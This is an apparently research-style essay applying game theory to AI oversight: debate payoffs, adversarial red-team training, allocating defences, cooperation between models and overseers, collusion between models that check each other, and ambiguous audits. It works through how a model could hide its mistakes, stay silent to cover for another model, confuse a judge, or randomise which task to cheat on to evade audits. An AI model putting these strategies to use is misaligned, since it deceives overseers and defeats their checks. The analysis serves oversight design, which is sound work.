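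The effect on the debaters depends on the reward they get when the judge withholds a verdict. If each gets 0.5, a dishonest prover that expects to win a clear debate only 20% to 40% of the time does better by confusing the judge. Something similar seems to have happened in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, where the reward was the average of eight votes and an even split gave both sides 0.5. The critic learned to quibble over the wording of problems, which sometimes got it part of the reward but rarely a majority of the votes.

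Giving both sides a low payoff when the judge withholds a verdict doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each side gets 0.1 for a withheld verdict and can still concede for 0.25. An honest critic that faces an obfuscated argument expects the judge to withhold, so it concedes, and the false answer stands.

A better rule puts the burden of proof on the prover, so that a withheld verdict gives the prover 0 and its opponent 1. The prover then gains nothing from obfuscation, and the payoffs still add up to 1. The two recent protocols treat unstable arguments this way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that their protocol rejects some true answers, because it can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. A prover with both a stable and an unstable argument for a true answer has a strong reason to use the stable one. The burden of proof also gives the critic a reason to make sound arguments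 look fragile. Li and colleagues limit this by having the critic calculate an argument's sensitivity from the argument's structure rather than give an opinion.

The overseer can pay the debaters as if the judge had rejected the answer and still report it to users as unproven. Scottish courts had a "not proven" verdict, which acquitted the defendant without suggesting innocence. In Daughety and Reinganum's model, adding this verdict makes innocent defendants better off and guilty ones worse off, because outsiders can draw more accurate conclusions from an acquittal. Users of a debate system would benefit similarly because they wouldn't mistake an answer that nobody could verify for one that the critic had refuted.

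## Red-teaming: spreading defences against an unknown attacker

In a debate, both sides are trying to win, so doubt about the opponent leaves their expected payoffs unchanged. The people who attack a deployed model are more varied. Some look for its weakest point, while others repeat something they found online. A defender that must choose in advance which attacks to prepare for can lose a lot by misjudging the attackers, or by treating them all as experts.

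The training methods and security models below are published. The coverage example, its variations and the other worked numbers are direct calculations.

### Training attackers and defenders together

Liu and colleagues' red-teaming game, described earlier, is zero-sum. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that this makes the attacker's task too easy, because it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a helpful answer. They instead reward the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. They also penalise both models for drifting far from their starting versions. They argue that the game then has a unique Nash equilibrium, because each prompt has a single best reply and the attacker has a single best strategy against those replies.

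On this account, as in *MAGIC*, the defender doesn't need to predict the attacker because it sees the prompt before it answers. But it doesn't see the user's intent. If a harmful or a harmless user could have sent the same prompt, the best reply depends on how common each kind of user is, and therefore on what attackers do. Training also covers only some of the possible prompts, so the defender has to decide where to focus its limited effort.

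Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, compared three of these methods on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. WildJailbreak and DAN are collections of prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards:

| Training method | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmful answers, DAN | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 85.9% | 39.3% | 99.2% |
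| Liu and colleagues | 41.1% | 36.6% | 98.4% |
| Paulus and colleagues | 8.5% | 10.3% | 94.4% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, smaller attacker | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, larger attacker | 21.2% | 24.0% | 88.8% |

The comparison is rough, because the second and third rows come from Paulus and colleagues, who judged answers differently. In their tests, the original model gave harmful answers to 69.6% of the WildJailbreak prompts. Still, a stronger attacker seems to produce a safer defender. When they stopped their attacker from learning better attacks, the defender's rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 16.6%.

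Trained attackers also tend to repeat themselves. Liu and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. When the defender was learning too, no tactic exceeded 30%. But Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker narrowed its attacks even against a learning defender, and they suspect this is why their defender did relatively badly on DAN. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reproduced the narrowing in three runs with a different defender model. The average difference in meaning between attacks fell to about 62% of its original level, while the attacker's success rate against the original defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points.

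*Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) trains four attackers against four defenders and periodically replaces the weakest. In its jailbreak tests, this cut the attack success rate from 36.0% to 4.6%. The defenders face several attackers, but their reward depends on average performance, so they don't learn to plan for the most damaging one.

### Dividing one unit of coverage

Suppose a defender has one unit of coverage to divide between two kinds of attack. An uncovered attack of kind X costs 10, an uncovered attack of kind Y costs 4, and a covered attack costs nothing. The defender puts c on X and 1 − c on Y. These numbers can also be the probabilities of covering each kind, an interpretation that *Continuation-Adjusted Full-Support Indifference in a Feedback Stackelberg Attacker--Defender Attrition Game* (2025) applies to identical resources that a defender can place freely. If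 a share x of attacks are of kind X, the expected loss per attack is

10x(1 − c) + 4(1 − x)c = 10x + (4 − 14x)c.

A determined attacker chooses whichever kind does more damage. The defender therefore does best by making the expected damage from each kind equal, so that 10(1 − c) = 4c. This gives c = 10/14, or about 0.714, on X and an expected loss of 2.86. The attacker's Nash mix must leave the defender indifferent, so 4 − 14x = 0 and x is about 0.286.

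The defender should choose this split whether or not the attacker can see it. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proves a similar result for many security games in which the attacker has a single resource, but the result can fail when the attacker has several.

If the defender is instead sure that half of all attacks are of kind X, regardless of what it covers, its expected loss is 5 − 3c, so it covers only X and expects to lose 2 per attack. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, found the same contrast in a model of protecting sites. A defender facing chance events should concentrate its resources on the sites where they do the most good, whereas one facing an adversary should spread them to protect the most vulnerable sites.

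An ambiguity-averse defender can choose either to cover only X or to use the Nash split, depending on the range of shares it considers possible. If the share of X could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, more coverage of X reduces the loss at every share in the range, so the defender still covers only X, with a worst-case loss of 2.8. If the range is 0.2 to 0.8, covering only X could lose 3.2, so the defender switches to the Nash split, which loses 2.86 at every share.

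### When every attacker looks like an expert

The switch comes when the range extends below 0.286, the attacker's Nash mix. Against that mix, the defender loses 2.86 however it divides coverage. Once the defender's set of priors includes the mix, no division can have a worst-case loss below 2.86, and the Nash split guarantees a loss of exactly 2.86. Similarly, in any finite zero-sum game, if a player's set of priors includes an equilibrium strategy of the opponent, the player's maximin strategy is a best choice, even if the actual opponent plays badly.

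Suppose the defender estimates the share of X at 0.5, with doubt A. The lowest share it considers is 0.5(1 − A), which falls below the switching point of 0.286 when A exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. A defender that isn't ambiguity averse would switch at the same value of A if it believed that a fraction A of attacks came from a determined opponent who could see its coverage. The ambiguity-averse defender therefore acts as if nearly half of attacks came from such an opponent, although it may have no evidence that one exists.

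This loses more than necessary against ordinary misuse, which doesn't respond to the defences. If half of attacks are of kind X, the Nash split loses 2.86 per attack, 43% more than the 2 the defender would lose by covering only X. If 80% are, covering only X would lose 0.8. But the Nash split protects the defender from an attacker who would notice that Y was uncovered and make it lose 4 per attack.

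The imagined expert wants to do as much damage as possible, but real attackers may want something else, as in Paulus and colleagues' game. If attackers gained equally from X and Y, the Nash defence would cover both equally. An ambiguity-averse defender with the wider range would still put 0.714 on X, because its worst case depends only on its own losses.

A defender with good records of past misuse can avoid much of this loss by narrowing the range of probabilities it considers. It could also use a single prior. *VCAO* (2026) does this, assigning probabilities to advanced, opportunistic and insider attackers to divide a budget for finding flaws in operating systems. The defender loses less this way if the probabilities are about right, but has no protection if attackers change their methods in response.

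### Worst loss or worst regret

Minimising the largest regret is less extreme. Here the defender measures regret against the best it could have done if it had known the share of X. If the range runs from l to h and includes 0.286, the largest regret is smallest at

c = (h − 0.286) / (h − l).

For the range 0.2 to 0.8, this puts 0.857 on X. The largest regret is then 1.03, compared with 2.06 for the Nash split.

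| Actual attacks | Expected loss covering only X | Expected loss with Nash split | Expected loss with 0.857 on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of kind X | 3.20 | 2.86 | 3.03 |
| 50% of kind X | 2.00 | 2.86 | 2.43 |
| 80% of kind X | 0.80 | 2.86 | 1.83 |
| Determined attacker who sees the coverage | 4.00 | 2.86 | 3.43 |

Minimising regret also avoids sudden changes in coverage. If the range widens from 0.29–0.70 to 0.28–0.70, the defender that minimises its worst loss cuts its coverage of X from 1 to 0.714, while the one that minimises regret cuts it only to 0.986. Few defenders know the mix of attacks well enough to justify the larger cut over a difference of one percentage point. With the full range from 0 to 1, both rules give the Nash split.

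The two rules also agree if the defender measures regret after learning which attack came. The right coverage would have prevented the whole loss, so regret equals loss.

Security researchers have used regret to handle several kinds of uncertainty about attackers. Ma, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Sensor Allocation against Attackers with Uncertain Intentions*, place sensors without knowing which of several goals an attacker has. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016) describes a method for wildlife protection when the payoffs are known only within intervals. In Kouam, Rass and colleagues (2026), *A Stackelberg Model for Hybridization in Cryptography*, the defender chooses encryption methods at random against an attacker with an unknown budget. If this defender minimised the worst loss instead, it would plan only for the largest possible budget, since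 a richer attacker does at least as much damage.

Planning for the strongest attacker can even lead a defender to do less testing. In the game of Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, a defender pays for a rate m of finding its own flaws, and an attacker then decides how hard to search for them. If repairs take one unit of time on average, the attacker succeeds with probability

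1 − √(m/θ),

and gives up if m is at least θ. The number θ is higher for attackers with more skill or more to gain, and lower for those with higher costs.

Suppose the defender starts with m = 0.5, each additional unit costs 1, and a successful attack costs 10 on average. Against an attacker with θ = 4, the defender should raise m to 4, which deters the attack. Against one with θ = 16, deterrence is too expensive, and the best m is only 1.56. A defender that doesn't know which attacker it faces and minimises its worst-case loss plans for the stronger one and chooses 1.56. The weaker attacker, whom it could have deterred, then succeeds 37.5% of the time. Minimising the largest regret instead gives m = 3.15, which lowers that rate to about 11%.

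Minimising regret therefore seems the better default against ordinary misuse, while minimising the worst loss suits a defender that expects skilled attackers to study its defences and can't tolerate a single successful attack. Either way, the defender can plan only for threats it has already identified, as *On Game-Theoretic Risk Management (Part One)* (2015) also notes.

### When a red team finds nothing

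A red team's failure to find a flaw is evidence about the defences, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the team was to find a flaw if one existed. The failure doesn't directly narrow the range for the share of X, because it doesn't show which attacks people will try.

Majumdar and Chavan prove that if each round of testing has at least a probability ε of finding a given flaw, whatever happened in earlier rounds, the flaw survives t rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵗ. This assumes that repairs work and last. With N possible flaws, the probability that any survives is at most N(1 − ε)ᵗ. For 1,000 possible flaws and ε = 0.01, 991 rounds are enough to find and repair them all with at least 95% probability. If new features keep adding possible attacks, testing may eventually find each flaw, but there may always be newer ones it has not yet found.

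Suppose a defender puts the probability of a particular serious flaw between 10% and 50%, and a red team makes 300 attempts without finding it. If each attempt had a 1% chance of finding the flaw, updating each prior gives a range of about 0.5% to 4.7%. If the chance might have been as low as 0.1%, the high end is still 43%. If the red team might have been unable to find such a flaw at all, the high end stays at 50% however many attempts it makes. A maxmin defender that requires a probability below 9% to deploy the model would deploy only in the first case.

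The later cases are more plausible because trained attackers narrow their tactics. An attacker that has settled on a few successful tactics may be very good at finding familiar flaws and almost unable to find others. If it then stops succeeding, the defender may have fixed only the flaws that those tactics exploit. Pahwa and colleagues found that a defender's training reward keeps rising when its attacker stops improving, so the reward doesn't show whether the defender is improving or the attacker has stalled. They instead measure progress against an outside attacker and past opponents.

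A clean result can also change how the defender should divide its coverage. Suppose tests on X find nothing, and the defender halves the expected cost of an uncovered X attack to 5. The attacker's Nash probability of attacking X is now 0.444, which lies inside the range 0.3 to 0.7. The averse defender therefore moves from covering only X to the new Nash split, which puts 0.556 on X. But if it thinks the red team might have been unable to detect this kind of flaw, its worst-case cost for an uncovered X attack is still 10, and it continues to cover only X.

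To learn more from a clean result, a defender has to raise the lowest plausible chance of finding a flaw. The defender can plant known flaws and see how many the red team finds, although this mainly tests its ability to find similar flaws, or combine methods that miss different flaws. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, a method's contribution to the overall chance of finding a flaw depends on its own chance of finding it and how often the defender uses it. If only human testers can find a certain flaw, with a 1% chance per round, and they are used in one round in ten, the overall chance is 0.1% per round. After 300 clean rounds, the high end of the earlier range is again 43%, compared with 4.7% if human testers had been used in every round.

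This matters for choosing which test to run next when attempts are limited. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) studies this problem for a fixed library of attacks. A scheduler that favours the attacks that have worked so far will probably find more flaws at first, but it will rarely try those that have found little. When it stops finding flaws, a cautious defender still has to assume that there are flaws only the rarely tried attacks can detect.

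## Repeated dealings: cooperation with the overseer and collusion between models

Auditors, debaters and red teams often face the same opponent again, so a player has to consider how its present choice will affect later rounds. If both players know how many rounds remain, Nash reasoning can rule out cooperation even when both would gain from it. Doubt about the other player can restore cooperation, and it can also stop two models from covering for each other.

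The theorems below are published. The numerical examples and their application to AI are direct calculations.

### Why cooperation unravels

Suppose a model can report its own mistakes or hide them, and its overseer can treat reported mistakes leniently or penalise them. Reporting and leniency count as cooperating, and hiding and penalising count as defecting. With the model's payoff first, one task looks like this:

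| | Overseer cooperates | Overseer defects |
|---|---|---|
| Model cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Model defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

Backward induction solves a repeated game by starting from the last round. If there are exactly two tasks, nothing follows the second, so both players defect on it. Both can foresee this, so neither expects its behaviour on the first task to affect the second. Defecting on the first task therefore gains a player 1, so both defect there too. The same argument works for any known number of tasks. Over 20 tasks, each player gets 20, whereas mutual cooperation would have given each 60.

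*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) notes that participants in experiments commonly cooperate for at least part of the game and earn more than the theory predicts.

### How doubt can stop the unravelling

Dow and Werlang showed that backward induction can fail in the twice-repeated prisoner's dilemma if the players doubt their predictions of each other, even when those predictions are right. The version here uses the payoffs above and beliefs chosen to show the mechanism.

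Each player predicts that its partner will cooperate on the first task and defect on the second. But it gives a weight of up to A to the possibility that the partner is a copier, which does on the second task whatever the player did on the first. The player doesn't know how a copier would begin. Its total payoffs from its two main plans are:

| Partner | Cooperate, then defect | Defect twice |
|---|---|---|
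| Cooperates, then defects (the prediction) | 3 + 1 = 4 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Copier that begins by cooperating | 3 + 4 = 7 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Copier that begins by defecting | 0 + 4 = 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

Cooperating first is worth 4 in the worst case. Defecting twice is worth 5(1 − A) + 2A = 5 − 3A in the worst case, because the partner might be a copier that begins by defecting. A maxmin player therefore cooperates on the first task if A is at least 1/3, since none of its other plans does better. If both players reason this way, both predictions are correct, and the result is a Dow–Werlang equilibrium.

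The first step of backward induction still holds, since both players defect on the second task. The second step fails because neither player is sure that its first choice won't affect the second task. Cooperating first loses 1 if the prediction is right, but the player accepts this loss to guard against a partner that would punish it for defecting.

The player's choice depends on both the size of the doubt and the behaviours it covers. Suppose the partner might also defect twice whatever the player does. Cooperating first would yield only 1 against such a partner, and defecting twice would yield 2. If up to d of the total doubt A could fall on this kind of partner, cooperating is worth 4 − 3d and defecting is still worth 5 − 3A, so the player cooperates only if A exceeds d by at least 1/3. When the partner might behave in any way, d equals A and the player always defects. The standard contaminated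 beliefs used earlier therefore don't stop the unravelling here.

An optimist may cooperate in the hope of meeting a copier that begins by cooperating, whereas a pessimist cooperates for fear of one that begins by defecting. Under the mixed rule, with weight α on the worst case, cooperating is worth 4 + 3A(1 − α) and defecting is worth 5 − 3Aα, so cooperation is better when A is above 1/3, whatever α is. If the only possible copier were one that begins by cooperating, a maxmin player would defect at every level of doubt.

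### Reputation as an explanation

Kreps and his co-authors had explained cooperation without appealing to ambiguity. In their main model, one player assigns a single probability δ to the other always playing tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the opponent's previous move. If the second player is actually self-interested, its first defection would reveal this, and both would defect from then on. It therefore imitates tit-for-tat while enough rounds remain to make the reputation worth keeping.

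Scale the payoffs so that mutual defection gives 0 and mutual cooperation gives 1, and let a lone defector get a and a lone cooperator get b. Kreps and colleagues prove that neither player defects while more than

1 + (2a − 4b + 2δ) / δ

rounds remain, in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players. The payoffs used here become a = 1.5 and b = −0.5. With δ = 0.1, the limit is 53 rounds, so the players cooperate on at least the first 947 of 1,000 tasks. With δ = 0.01, they cooperate on at least the first 497. The bound is loose. Even when one player is certain that the other plays tit-for-tat, the formula can leave room for defection in the last ten rounds, when only the last should see any.

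The cooperation survives even if the first player knows that the second is an ordinary one, as long as the second isn't sure that the first knows this. Other doubts support cooperation less reliably. If the only doubt is whether the other player might enjoy mutual cooperation, both players must have it, and even then cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the reputation model on people and found that it predicted their behaviour well.

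The cooperation this explanation predicts should only partly reassure an overseer. A model that intends to defect near the end behaves exactly like a reliably cooperative one until then, so a long clean record is weak evidence of how it will behave on the last few tasks.

The two explanations differ in what the players must believe. In a two-task game, a player with a single belief needs to put the probability that its partner is a copier at 1/3 or more in order to cooperate, and this belief is wrong if the partner isn't one. An ambiguity-averse player can include the correct probability in that case, 0, in its range and still cooperate. Rothe (2009), in *Uncertainty Aversion and Equilibrium*, argues that under ordinary theory a rational player must hold a specific belief about a non-rational opponent, and that non-additive beliefs remove this requirement. The two-task example only partly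 supports this argument, because its players don't need an exact probability but do need to suspect copiers much more than unconditional defectors.

### Doubt that begins with a surprise

Other theories let ambiguity arise mainly after an unexpected move. In Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey (2017), in *Ambiguity and the Centipede Game*, a player starts with doubt A about its prediction and revises it during play. If the prediction gave an event probability π, then after the event the doubt is

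A / (A + (1 − A)π).

With A = 0.1, an event to which the player had given probability 0.2 raises the doubt to about 0.36, and one to which it had given probability 0 raises the doubt to 1. An ambiguity-averse player whose doubt reaches 1 switches to maximin reasoning. In the prisoner's dilemma it then defects, because defecting guarantees 1 per task and cooperating guarantees nothing.

Researchers have mostly studied surprises in the centipede game. Two players take turns, and each can stop the game or pass, which slightly lowers their own payoff and raises the other player's by more. Under backward induction, the first player stops immediately, although people usually pass for a while. Eichberger and colleagues found that ambiguity-averse players also stop immediately, because stopping guarantees a known payoff. In their model, players cooperate only if they are moderately optimistic.

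Rothe (2000), in *Uncertainty Aversion and Backward Induction*, concludes instead that players pass early in the game and stop late, provided the game is long enough and their aversion to ambiguity is limited. A player that departs from the predicted path counts as non-rational, and only then does its opponent face ambiguity. To see why the aversion must be limited, suppose passing always subtracts 1 from a player's payoff and adds 3 if the opponent passes next. A surprised player passes only if the lowest probability it considers for the opponent passing is at least 1/3. Full maximin reasoning sets this probability to 0, so the player stops.

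In *Irrationality and ambiguity in extensive games*, Stauber (2017) also treats deviations as signs of an irrational player with an ambiguous strategy, but proves that the resulting equilibria are always Nash equilibria. In every Nash equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds, both players defect throughout, so this approach can't restore cooperation there.

### Is it reasonable to doubt a correct prediction?

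A critic can accept that players are ambiguity averse and still reject the doubt in the two-task example, because nobody with these payoffs would copy on the last task. Defecting is better there whatever happened before. Lo (1995), in *Extensive Form Games with Uncertainty Averse Players*, requires all of a player's priors to allow exactly the same strategies, and each of these strategies must remain a best response wherever the player expects it to lead. Copying does not meet this requirement, so the unravelling returns.

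A player's doubt should also fall when its predictions come true. Under the updating rule above, it stays the same if the player was certain of the prediction. A model with a doubt of 0.4 would still have a doubt of 0.4 after 1,000 such predictions about its overseer came true, which is hard to defend.

Battigalli (2019) suggests a partial defence. Players in a sequential game observe at most the moves actually made, so they don't see how others would respond to a move that nobody makes. A model that has never hidden a mistake may therefore have no evidence about how its overseer would react if it did. But a model that has completed many two-task series has seen overseers defect on the second task after it cooperated on the first. A copier wouldn't do that, so experience would remove the doubt that the cooperation depends on.

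Requiring sensible behaviour after every possible history doesn't settle the dispute. *A notion of subgame perfect Nash equilibrium under Knightian uncertainty* (Werlang, 1997) imposes a version of this requirement and finds that early cooperation can survive in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but the same concept doesn't account for how people play the centipede game. Ambiguity is therefore a fairly weak explanation of cooperation when the players know each other well, and a stronger one when a model is new to its overseer.

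### A known number of tasks

Suppose a model and an overseer have 20 tasks together. Each predicts that the other will cooperate until the last task, but that if either defects earlier, both will defect from then on. If each has the doubt described earlier, of at least 1/3, about the last two tasks, both cooperate on the first 19 and each gets 58, instead of the 20 each would get if both always defected. A model that defects on task 18 gets 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 from the last three tasks, while cooperating on task 18 is worth at least 3 + 4 = 7. Defecting earlier loses more.

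This arrangement works only if the model suspects, just before the end, that the overseer might turn hostile and then copy it. An overseer can get the same cooperation more reliably by committing to copy the model's previous choice. A model that knows the overseer will do this gains 1 by defecting on task 19 but loses 3 on task 20, so it cooperates until the last task.

The overseer can also avoid announcing which task is the last. If another task follows each one with probability p, a model facing a committed copier has an expected payoff of 3 / (1 − p) from always cooperating and 4 + p / (1 − p) from always defecting, so it cooperates if p is at least 1/3. The number of rounds is common knowledge if both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that two ordinary players can cooperate in a Nash equilibrium if their knowledge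 of the number of rounds falls even slightly short of common knowledge.

But being vague about p can lead the model to defect. If the model's only information is that p lies between 0.2 and 0.6, its worst case is a short series with p = 0.2. Cooperating is then worth 3.75 and always defecting 4.25, so a maxmin model defects. If the model's net payoff from every task were negative, its worst case would be a long series, and it could cooperate. The overseer should therefore guarantee a minimum chance of further work and leave only the exact end unknown.

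### Collusion between two models

Cooperation is harmful when two models cooperate against their overseer. Suppose each model checks the other's work and can either expose a violation or stay silent:

| | Second model stays silent | Second model exposes |
|---|---|---|
| First model stays silent | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| First model exposes | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Mutual silence is a Nash equilibrium, since a model that expects silence gets 3 by staying silent and 2 by exposing. Mutual exposure is also a Nash equilibrium. The overseer can't determine from Nash reasoning alone which to expect.

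Now suppose each model predicts, with doubt A, that the other will stay silent. In the worst case, staying silent is worth 3(1 − A) and exposing the other is worth 2, so silence is better only if A is below 1/3. If either model's doubt is above 1/3, that model exposes the other, and mutual silence is no longer an equilibrium. Both equilibria remain if both doubts are below 1/3.

The effect depends on how ambiguity-averse the models are. Under the mixed rule, silence is worth 3 − 3αA, so collusion fails only if αA exceeds 1/3. For α = 0.55, roughly the mild aversion seen in the investment experiment described earlier, collusion fails only if A exceeds 0.61.

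An overseer can lower this threshold by raising the reward for exposing violations. If the reward is 2.7, a maxmin model exposes once its doubt exceeds 10%. The overseer can also include partners that always expose violations. If 20% of partners do so and the models know it, silence is worth 2.4(1 − A), and the threshold falls from 1/3 to 1/6. If more than a third do so, exposing is better than silence even without ambiguity. Copies of the same model are probably the worst partners because they may predict each other very well. Models from different developers would have more reason to doubt each other.

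Exposing a partner must also be safe for the informer, because the partner might retaliate and reduce the informer's payoff by L. The worst-case payoff from exposing is then 2 − AL, so a maxmin model stays silent whenever A(3 − L) is at most 1. The threshold for A rises from 1/3 without retaliation to 1/2 when L = 1, and when L = 2 the model stays silent at every level of doubt. Keeping the source of a report secret therefore matters even if retaliation is rare.

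### Why doubt has opposite effects

In each of these games, a player compares what its actions yield if its prediction is right with what they yield in the worst case that it takes seriously. If those payoffs are u and w for cooperating, and u′ and w′ for the alternative, then cooperating is better when

(1 − A)(u − u′) + A(w − w′) > 0.

Doubt moves the player towards the action that does better when the prediction fails:

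| Game and doubt | If the prediction is right: cooperate, alternative | In the worst case: cooperate, alternative | The player cooperates when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, partner may be a copier | 4, 5 | 4, 2 | A is above 1/3 |
| Two tasks, partner may do anything | 4, 5 | 1, 2 | never |
| Collusion, partner may expose | 3, 2 | 0, 2 | A is below 1/3 |
| Collusion, partner may also retaliate for 2 | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | A is below 1 |

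Cooperating protects a model from punishment for defecting in the first row, while exposing its partner protects it from betrayal in the third. An overseer that wants models to cooperate with it but not with each other should therefore make clear that it won't penalise a cooperative model, and leave the models unsure about each other.

Economists have found a similar reversal in markets. In *Ambiguity and Social Interaction* (Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper, 2007), pessimistic firms that choose quantities fear that their rivals will produce a lot, so they produce less themselves. This raises prices and can look like collusion. Pessimistic firms that choose prices fear that their rivals will charge little, so they cut their own prices. The paper also shows that some games with several equilibria have only one when there is enough ambiguity.

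### Infra-Bayesian haggling

Infra-Bayesian agents, which plan for the worst case within a set of possibilities, might also learn to cooperate through haggling. Researchers working on infra-Bayesianism have proposed this learning rule for games that repeat indefinitely. Each agent knows its own rewards, sees what the others do, and cares almost as much about later rounds as about the present one.

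An agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the others. Each hypothesis is a small state machine that specifies, in each state, which actions the others might take in response to the agent's action, but gives no probabilities. The value of a hypothesis is the average reward that the agent can guarantee if the hypothesis is true. The agent first adopts a hypothesis with a high value, plays the best policy for it, and drops it once the others do something the hypothesis rules out. It then tries another, and the reward it aims for falls over time. One hypothesis allows every action, so the agent always has at least one left.

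In the prisoner's dilemma above, both agents might begin with the hypothesis that the other always cooperates, which promises a payoff of 4 for defecting. Both defect, see that they were wrong, and lower their demands. If they do so at similar speeds, they may reach hypotheses that promise 3 for mutual cooperation. If one lowers its demands somewhat faster, it may accept a worse bargain, in which it always cooperates and the other sometimes defects. If one lowers its demands much faster, both may end up defecting.

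The claim is that two agents will typically reach an outcome close to Pareto-efficient, meaning that neither could gain without the other losing. Ordinary Nash equilibria of indefinitely repeated games allow such outcomes but also many worse ones. The argument for efficiency relies on "password" hypotheses. Under such a hypothesis, once the agent plays a certain sequence of actions, the others will cooperate as long as it does. The argument requires the agents to give these hypotheses enough prior weight, complete their passwords at the same time and stay synchronized afterwards.

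The proofs cover much less than this. They show that if one of an agent's hypotheses is true, a sufficiently patient agent eventually averages at least that hypothesis's value. They also show that the list of hypotheses can grow with the agent's patience until it includes any given hypothesis of this kind. The main assumption is that the agent can always return to a hypothesis's starting state, which excludes a partner that never forgives a defection, such as the one predicted in the 20-task example. The hypotheses also leave out random behaviour. In matching pennies, the hypothesis that allows everything guarantees only −1, while flipping a fair coin guarantees the player an expected 0.

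Convergence to efficient outcomes is still a conjecture, supported by an informal argument but no simulations. With three players, even the informal argument doesn't imply efficiency. In one example, two players settle on payoffs of 2 each and leave the third with 0, although payoffs of 3, 3 and 1 were available. In another, two players who choose each other get 5/12 each and the third gets 0, while all three get 1/3 if no two players choose each other. A player that tries to join a pair expects 2/3 × 5/12, or about 0.28, which is less than 1/3.

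An outcome that is efficient for the players can also be bad for the overseer. In the collusion game, the only Pareto-efficient outcome is mutual silence. Two haggling models might each begin with the hypothesis that the other always stays silent, under which each can get a payoff of 3. Both would then stay silent and see no reason to change. A one-shot maxmin model with a doubt above 1/3 would expose its partner instead. A haggling agent behaves differently because it is pessimistic within each hypothesis but optimistic in choosing which hypothesis to try. Knowing that an agent is infra-Bayesian is therefore not enough to predict whether it will collude.

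Frequently changing the models' partners may not prevent collusion. In a related theoretical result, members of a large population meet at random and learn to respond well to stable behaviour. If they live long enough, the population's stable states are Nash equilibria of the single-round game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such equilibrium is defection, so changing partners could destroy useful cooperation. In the collusion game, everyone staying silent is still an equilibrium unless the overseer also raises the reward for exposing collusion or adds partners that reliably expose it.

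## Testing whether the effect survives randomisation and learning

When an overseer deals with a model repeatedly, the model has several tasks to choose between and a growing record of the overseer's behaviour. Either can undo a benefit the overseer hoped to get from ambiguity. The overseer should therefore check whether the model can hedge, whether experience will resolve its uncertainty, and whether it will keep to its plans when it learns something new. The theorems below come from economics, and the audit examples are direct calculations.

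### Hedging with a coin

Suppose an overseer will audit exactly one of a model's two tasks. The model knows only that each task's chance of an audit is between 0.4 and 0.6. It has time to cheat on one task, which earns a bonus of 1.1, and it loses 2 if caught, so its deterrence threshold is 0.55. In the worst case, cheating on either task changes its payoff by 1.1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.1. A maxmin model that can't randomise over which task to cheat on therefore doesn't cheat.

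Now let the model toss a fair coin to choose the task. If the chance of an audit is a for task 1, it is 1 − a for task 2, and the audit catches the model with probability

a/2 + (1 − a)/2 = 0.5.

Cheating now gains 1.1 − 1 = 0.1 whatever a is, so the model cheats. It would also have cheated if the overseer had announced even odds, so the ambiguity adds no deterrence.

The coin doesn't have to be fair. If the model picks task 1 with probability p, its highest chance of getting caught is 0.5 + 0.1 × |2p − 1|, which is below 0.55 for any p between 0.25 and 0.75. Language models have difficulty producing exact probabilities, but that would therefore not protect the overseer. A model with time to cheat on both tasks doesn't need a coin. The overseer will catch it exactly once, so it gains 2.2 and loses 2.

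### Why a principal gains nothing from an agent that can randomise

*Ambiguous Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for a principal who pays an agent. The principal can't see the agent's action, so payments depend on an observed outcome that is partly due to chance. An ambiguous contract is a set of payment rules, and the agent values each action by the rule that pays least for that action.

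If the agent can't randomise, ambiguity can be very profitable. The following numbers reproduce the payoffs in one of their examples. A job has two parts, and working on either one costs the agent 0.25 and succeeds half the time. Careful work costs 0.75 and always produces one of the two parts, with equal probability. The contract pays 1.5 for one part but doesn't specify which. Careful work then earns 0.75 on average whichever part is paid for, which just covers its cost. If the agent works on only one part, the contract may pay for the other, leaving a loss of 0.25, so the agent works carefully. A clear contract would have to pay 1 on average for careful work.

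The agent can flip a coin to decide whether to work only on A or only on B. Under either rule, it then has a 1/4 chance of producing the part that pays, so its expected payoff is 0.375 − 0.25 = 0.125. This is higher than its payoff from careful work, so the ambiguous contract fails.

Dütting and colleagues prove that ambiguous contracts give the principal no advantage over clear ones once the agent can randomise. Without randomisation, if no outcome harms the principal, the best payoff with an ambiguous contract can be up to n − 1 times the best payoff with a clear one, where n is the number of actions. If outcomes can be harmful, this ratio has no upper limit. An optimal ambiguous contract needs at most n − 1 payment rules, and *Succinct Ambiguous Contracts* (2025) studies principals limited to fewer.

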